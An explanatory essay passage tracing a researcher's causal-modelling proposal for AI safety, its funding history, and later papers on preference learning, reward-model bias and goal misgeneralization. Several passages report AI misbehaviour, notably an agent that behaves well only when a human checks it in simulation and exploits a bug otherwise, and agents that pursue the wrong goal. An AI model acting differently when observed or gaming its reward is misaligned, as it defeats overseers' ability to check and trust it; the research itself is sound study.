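Holtman, an independent researcher, had used causal models in his own work on AI safety. He was not sure which sub-problem Moreno Casares wanted to address, and asked whether it was causal learning of the human reward function or something else. The proposal was unclear on this, and could have meant either the causes of people's behaviour or the causes of their satisfaction.

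Holtman suggested several things to read, including the papers from two 2021 workshops on causality and his own paper, *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021). He thought that counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if something had been different, might have a major role in defining human values and social contracts.

In the paper, he points out that people often expect decision-makers to ignore things they know. For example, a business owner should treat male and female customers alike, even if one group is more profitable. Applying this to an AI system means requiring its world model to be wrong in a specific way. He imagines a company whose AI learns which customers are likely to complain to the regulator and provides certain expensive services only to them. If the developers could remove the regulator from the AI's world model, the AI would no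 longer have a reason to treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

Such a change is hard to make in an ordinary neural network, because what it has learned is spread over a huge set of numbers that nobody knows how to edit reliably. A causal model is easier to edit. Holtman cites Kusner and colleagues, who showed how to edit a learned causal model automatically so that it meets a criterion called counterfactual fairness. A decision about someone meets this criterion if it would have been the same had, say, their gender been different.

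This gave Moreno Casares a possible use for causal models, but also a complication. If people care about how a system makes its decisions, a reward model that scores only the results misses part of what they want. Different definitions of fairness can also conflict, and Holtman thought the people affected should choose between them through debate. More data on individual preferences would not settle that choice.

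Holtman added that researchers had mostly built such systems by hand, but that machine learning might conceivably build them from suitable training data. Moreno Casares listed the literature he knew best, on causal reinforcement learning, causality in language processing, and Schölkopf's work, but did not say which sub-problem he meant.

### The funding decisions

On 23 March 2022, Moreno Casares published *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible. The post summarized the feedback he had received on the proposal. He wrote that most of the negative feedback was that it was "still a bit too high level", and that most people thought the idea was worth trying, even if he was not the right person to try it.

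The criticism seems fair, since he had not chosen an algorithm or a measure of success. He believed the whole field had the same weakness, and argued in the same post that the top priority in AI safety was to make the problem concrete enough for researchers to get absorbed in small parts of it. When a reader suggested that he work on this himself, he said it would be a good objective for the postdoc, but that he would probably need a couple of years in a field before he could pose good questions. He seems to have expected to work out the details during the postdoc, whereas his critics wanted more of them beforehand.

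By then, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term prospects, had approved funding for Moreno Casares. His applications to FLI and Open Philanthropy had reached the second round. Because the three applications were similar, he argued that evaluating them independently might better show how useful people thought the project was.

The Fund's approval was weak evidence of this. Moreno Casares later thought that it had most likely funded him because he was changing careers. In their grants report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the Fund's acceptance rate as 50% from January 2022 to April 2023, not counting applications it rejected without a full review. The evaluators were also not entirely independent of one another. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Fund's money in 2022 and employed its chair, Asya Bergal, who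 had helped write the call for proposals. However, Bergal warned readers not to take a grant from the Fund as a sign that Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund the same person.

FLI had declined his application by 9 April. He thought one reason was the proposal itself and another was probably an interview in which he had not managed to explain why the causal perspective could be useful. There was also a lot of competition, as almost 100 people applied for PhD and postdoctoral fellowships and FLI funded eight PhD students and one postdoc (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). One of the PhD students was Zhijing Jin, whose research included connecting language processing with causality, so FLI was evidently willing to fund work on causality.

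Open Philanthropy was behind schedule and had not answered by 9 April. By then, Moreno Casares had more or less decided to work remotely for the quantum computing company Xanadu so that he could stay near his girlfriend. In the 2023 revision of his plan, *Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had accepted the proposal and that he had decided to postpone the postdoc.

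Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists the recipients of $14,459,002 in grants from the call. It includes Victor Veitch under techniques for enhancing human feedback, but does not include Moreno Casares. It does not describe the individual grants, so Veitch's grant may have been for this project or another.

A later version of the list, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), gives a total of $16,604,737 and names Veitch but not Moreno Casares. His absence means little, because this version omits all four people whom the earlier list named without an institution.

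### The plan to explain papers

While waiting for Open Philanthropy's decision, Moreno Casares asked LessWrong readers for advice in *How to write a LW sequence to learn a topic?*. He was thinking of spending one day a week, at weekends, on a series of posts explaining papers on causality in machine learning. The series would cover causal representation learning, causal incentives and causality more generally. He called this a "lesser alternative" to the postdoc, but hoped it would teach him enough to do original research later.

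After that, only one of PabloAMC's LessWrong posts explains a causality paper. He then published the 2023 revision, and his later posts are mainly about AI evaluation and policy.

The one explanation, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, covers a paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt on agents whose actions a human may override. One of the algorithms they studied was Q-learning, which scores every action in every situation. It updates each score as though the agent will take the best-scoring action next, ignoring possible overrides, so the agent learns to behave as it would without them.

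In one experiment, an agent could do a task properly or exploit a bug, and a human checked its behaviour in a simulation. An agent trained only to maximise its reward learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the bug outside it. The Q-learning agent behaved as if there were no supervisor, but this indifference to overrides is not always desirable. In two other tests, the agents that correctly left their off-switch alone also drank whisky, which gave them a small reward but made their later actions much more random.

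Moreno Casares ended the post by questioning part of his own agenda. People had often told him that research on causal incentives was limited mainly because agents have no causal diagram in their minds to analyse. This objection was the main reason he had made causal representation learning central to his plans. But Langlois and Everitt had shown that the training algorithm is sometimes enough to predict or design an agent's behaviour without such a diagram. Their result weakens the case for the fourth project, on agents' incentives. It does not affect the argument about robustness, because we can know how an agent responds to being overridden without knowing what the person overriding it wants.

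## The 2023 revision and later research on the same question

Moreno Casares wrote the 2023 revision for a contest on goal misgeneralization, which Beckstead and Bergal had called "competent misgeneralization" in Open Philanthropy's request. His revision was less ambitious than the 2022 proposal, and he was more candid in it about what could go wrong.

### A smaller plan

The 2022 proposal began with Atari games, where a system would have to find its variables in the pixels. The revision begins with gridworlds, like the one with the diamonds and rocks, where the system can observe everything except the human's preferences. Researchers would test the best existing methods for inverse reinforcement learning or learning from human feedback in these gridworlds and on published examples of goal misgeneralization. Moreno Casares wanted simple environments because ideas are easy to falsify in them.

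A failure would be easier to interpret, because poor vision could not explain why a method failed to infer preferences when it could observe everything else. A success would show less than in Atari, because the system would not have had to find the variables for itself.

He then wanted to work out when the data cannot identify preferences, as with the cyclist and her two possible motives. He warned that testing may be unable to detect such cases, since some variables are hidden. But he thought developers could take precautions if they knew when these cases could arise. The 2022 proposal had mostly assumed that a system could learn the causal structure of preferences.

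The revision also limits causal modelling to preferences and leaves everything else to ordinary deep learning, because Moreno Casares partly agreed with critics who doubted that AI systems should represent everything with causal models. This would take fewer resources, but preferences are hard to model separately from everything else. A system can't apply a preference for correct answers without some representation of correctness. If the ordinary network supplies one feature that mixes correctness with length, a causal model built on that feature can't separate the two.

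Moreno Casares conceded that no method can separate perfectly correlated features. He hoped that if the correlation broke in a new environment, the system could adapt with a little new data. For the assistant that confuses correctness with length, this data would have to include short correct answers.

He also conceded that a system can learn what people want without pursuing it, and that his approach did not explain how to make a system pursue a chosen goal. He suggested testing whether an agent can stably maximise its own belief about what its goal should be, even when it has access to its sensory inputs and reward function. Finally, he conceded that the research might advance AI capabilities more than safety. This is plausible, since a method that helps a system cope with new situations is useful whatever the system's goal.

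For language, he suggested that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, might already contain causal models, a possibility that was not in the 2022 plan. If so, researchers could look for these causal models inside existing systems instead of training new ones.

### The contest

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered $100,000 for work on goal misgeneralization and on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown). The organisers extended the deadline to 1 May 2023 and received 118 entries. Seven won between $5,000 and $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. It does not name Moreno Casares, though one honourable mention for goal misgeneralization went to someone who asked to remain anonymous.

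Paul de Font-Reaulx proposed a similar idea in one of the winning entries. He argued that people can predict one another's preferences in new situations because values form a hierarchy, in which someone values one thing because they believe it leads to another. The cyclist, for example, may value cycling because it saves money. The judge John Wentworth found the idea novel and thought that such a structured representation could be more useful than a flat list of preferences. However, he saw little technical development in the paper, and readers had made much the same complaint about Moreno Casares's proposal.

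### What preference data can identify

The revision's question about identification now has a partial answer for language models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treated preference data like the results of a medical trial. The treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is the answer a person picks. A reward model has to predict what people would pick if they saw other texts. Developers can estimate this from past choices under three assumptions:

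- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make on seeing that prompt and those answers.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unobserved affects both which texts people see and what they choose.
- Positivity: every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

It then follows that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

L is 1 if the person picks answer y and 0 if they pick y′. The left side is the share of people who would pick y if everyone saw prompt x with these two answers. The right side is the share who picked y among those who actually saw them.

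Positivity is unrealistic for language, because most possible answers will never appear in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Positivity then only has to hold for combinations of features, and a model can predict choices between new answers from choices between old ones with the same features. The correctness-and-length data fail this weaker condition too, because they contain no short correct answers. The developers also have to find the right features, because leaving out one that matters will bias the estimates.

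These assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Data from several environments, for example, may allow weaker ones.

To see what happens when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with scores for qualities such as truthfulness. They generated choices from the rule

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

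The reward model received the texts and the choices but not the scores. It can learn the weights only from pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences in scores follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% when ρ is 0 and 14% when ρ is 0.9.

As the correlation between the two qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two qualities conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Conflicting pairs seem to be harder in any case, since accuracy was about 5 points lower on them even with no correlation, but it fell by nearly 7 more points as the correlation rose. The two qualities are also correlated in real data, at 0.63 across the whole of UltraFeedback.

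Unconfoundedness can fail when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and like those answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say they are the first to explicitly identify and address this kind of confounding in preference learning for AI alignment. Moreno Casares had made a similar but much less precise suggestion when he told Shpitser that unobserved preferences could act as a confounder.

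They tested it with HH-RLHF, a data set in which some people judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. The first group mostly asked for help, while the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for how each group would have judged the other's examples. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often a user's prompt matched their objective, from 50% of the time (no confounding) to 100%.

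They compared three reward models. The base model received the user's objective as an extra input. The second built one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective. The third added an adversary, a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, while the representation was trained to make that prediction hard. The table gives each model's accuracy when the prompt did not match the objective. Random guessing would score 50%.

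| Matching prompts in training | Base | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The causal designs helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples. When it contained none, they did slightly worse than the base model. The adversarial model still scored 68.4% on matched prompts, so a developer who tested it only on those would not have noticed the problem.

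All three models were given each user's objective, which developers usually don't know. The adversary could also remove useful information, because the type of prompt may affect which answer people want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this point elsewhere in the paper, with the example that people want more concise answers when they ask for a summary than for creative writing.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better model designs have limited benefit and that developers should change how they collect data. They suggest generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, asking about the cases where the model is least certain, and having people explain their choices. This approach is close to Moreno Casares's second project. They did not test these proposals, and they note that generating the pairs requires language models that can vary one feature at a time.

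Victor Veitch, with whom Moreno Casares would have worked, later wrote *RATE* (2025) with Reber and others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite it as a causal framework for understanding and evaluating spurious correlations in reward models.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) studied the case where developers know which bias they want to remove and have a measured stand-in for it, such as an answer's length. They proved that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover the hidden features that produce the text and are statistically independent of the stand-in. It can recover these features as a group, though not each one individually.

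The proof assumes that the text contains enough information to recover all the hidden features. It also assumes that changing the stand-in changes the probability of any event that depends on the biased group. Two values of the stand-in, such as long and short, can be enough.

The guarantee does not apply to the correctness-and-length example, because correctness is not independent of length. Correctness would fall into the biased group, so the method would discard what people care about.

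A second theorem covers biases that nobody has measured. It assumes several human judges, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of some of the features, and recovers the features that all the judges share. These match the genuine features only if every judge cares about all the genuine ones and no spurious feature influences every judge. The method will therefore treat flattery as a genuine value if it sways every judge, and will drop honesty if even one judge ignores it. The experiments cover only the case with a measured stand-in.

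In one of them, Ng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to some answers, mostly correct ones, and then weakened the link between the phrase and correctness in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy across the tests was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for an earlier method of removing bias. The theorem does not fully explain this success. If the two kinds of prompt they used were equally common, 40% of the correct answers in training carried the phrase, compared with only 10% of the incorrect ones. Correctness was then not independent of the phrase, so the theorem did not guarantee that the method would retain correctness.

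In the other experiment, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test data changed this pattern. The method's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. A reward model trained on all the features the method had learned, including the supposedly spurious ones, reached 55%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the new representation and not from discarding the biased part. Discarding it did reduce a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

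### Learning from stated reasons

A person can also say which feature matters. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attached a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". This combines behaviour with language, as Moreno Casares planned to do in his third project. Because each reason comes with a particular choice, the system does not have to work out which descriptions belong to which behaviour.

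A language model turns the reason into a vector u, and a trainable network turns a clip of a robot's behaviour into a vector v. The method then finds the part of v that lies along u:

v∥ = (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

The reward is the sum of a contribution from this part and one from the remainder, v − v∥. Training makes this part's contribution account for the person's choice between two clips. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder's contribution to be equal for both clips, so that the remainder cannot explain the choice.

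Hwang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two, and they swapped the colours for the test. With images as input, a reward model trained on a single task without reasons ranked 16.7% of pairs correctly for picking up the cube and 5.3% for pulling it. Training on all four tasks together raised these figures to 53.3% and 58.7%, and adding reasons with the strict version raised them to 96.0% and 98.0%.

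The mixture of colours across tasks was probably essential. The network has to learn what "larger" looks like, and if the larger cube had been red in every task, it could have learned that "larger" means red. The reason forces the four tasks to share one feature, which can't be colour because the larger cube's colour differs between tasks. The perfect correlation holds within each task but not across the whole data set, so the result is consistent with Moreno Casares's concession.

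Reasons did not help in every case. When the system received the state of the simulation instead of images, the strict version scored 86.0% on pulling, compared with 90.7% for joint training without reasons. People may not need to explain every choice. In a two-task version of the experiment, the method scored 78.3% on picking up the cube when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons, compared with 82.0% when all of them did and 60.0% when none did.

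A computer generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments, and the stated reason was always a real factor in the choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. They did not test reasons that are sincere but mistaken, like those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave.

### Altered games

Pong is a good candidate for the modified Atari games in Moreno Casares's first project. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are almost always at the same height, and agents learn to locate the ball by watching the paddle. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that agents that reach the maximum score do worse if the opponent is hidden or stops moving while the ball travels towards the player. People have no trouble with either change.

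Dillies and colleagues built a tool called COMET to recover the game's real causal rules. It matches objects on the screen to values in the emulator's memory, searches for equations that predict how those values change, and uses a language model to label them. From about 8,000 steps of one game played by a person, it correctly found the variables for the ball's speed. But it also inferred that the opponent's paddle copies the ball's vertical speed, when the paddle actually moves towards the ball. The search selected the wrong rule because it was simpler and nearly always fitted the data.

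COMET was designed to avoid shortcuts but had relied on one here. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed and checking whether the paddle's rule changes with it, or asking a language model to choose the more plausible rule. COMET also needs access to the game's memory, and nobody has a comparable record of a person's preferences. The paper does not report training an agent on the recovered rules, so it is unclear how much they would help an agent play an altered game.

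Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, did train agents, including some for CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. Their method uses causal representation learning to determine whether a new environment has changed how familiar variables behave or introduced new ones, then updates the relevant part of the model. In CoinRun, they trained on 500 levels and moved to harder ones with unfamiliar enemies. Their model could reconstruct images of these enemies, which the other methods failed to do. Across CoinRun, Atari and simpler environments, the method adapted from a few samples and outperformed the alternatives.

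This is good evidence that causal representations can help an agent adapt to a changed world, but the agent did not have to infer its goal from people. CoinRun is also the setting for one of the best-known examples of goal misgeneralization, published by Langosco and colleagues in 2022 and cited in the revision. Their agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Adding new enemies makes the game harder but does not show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.
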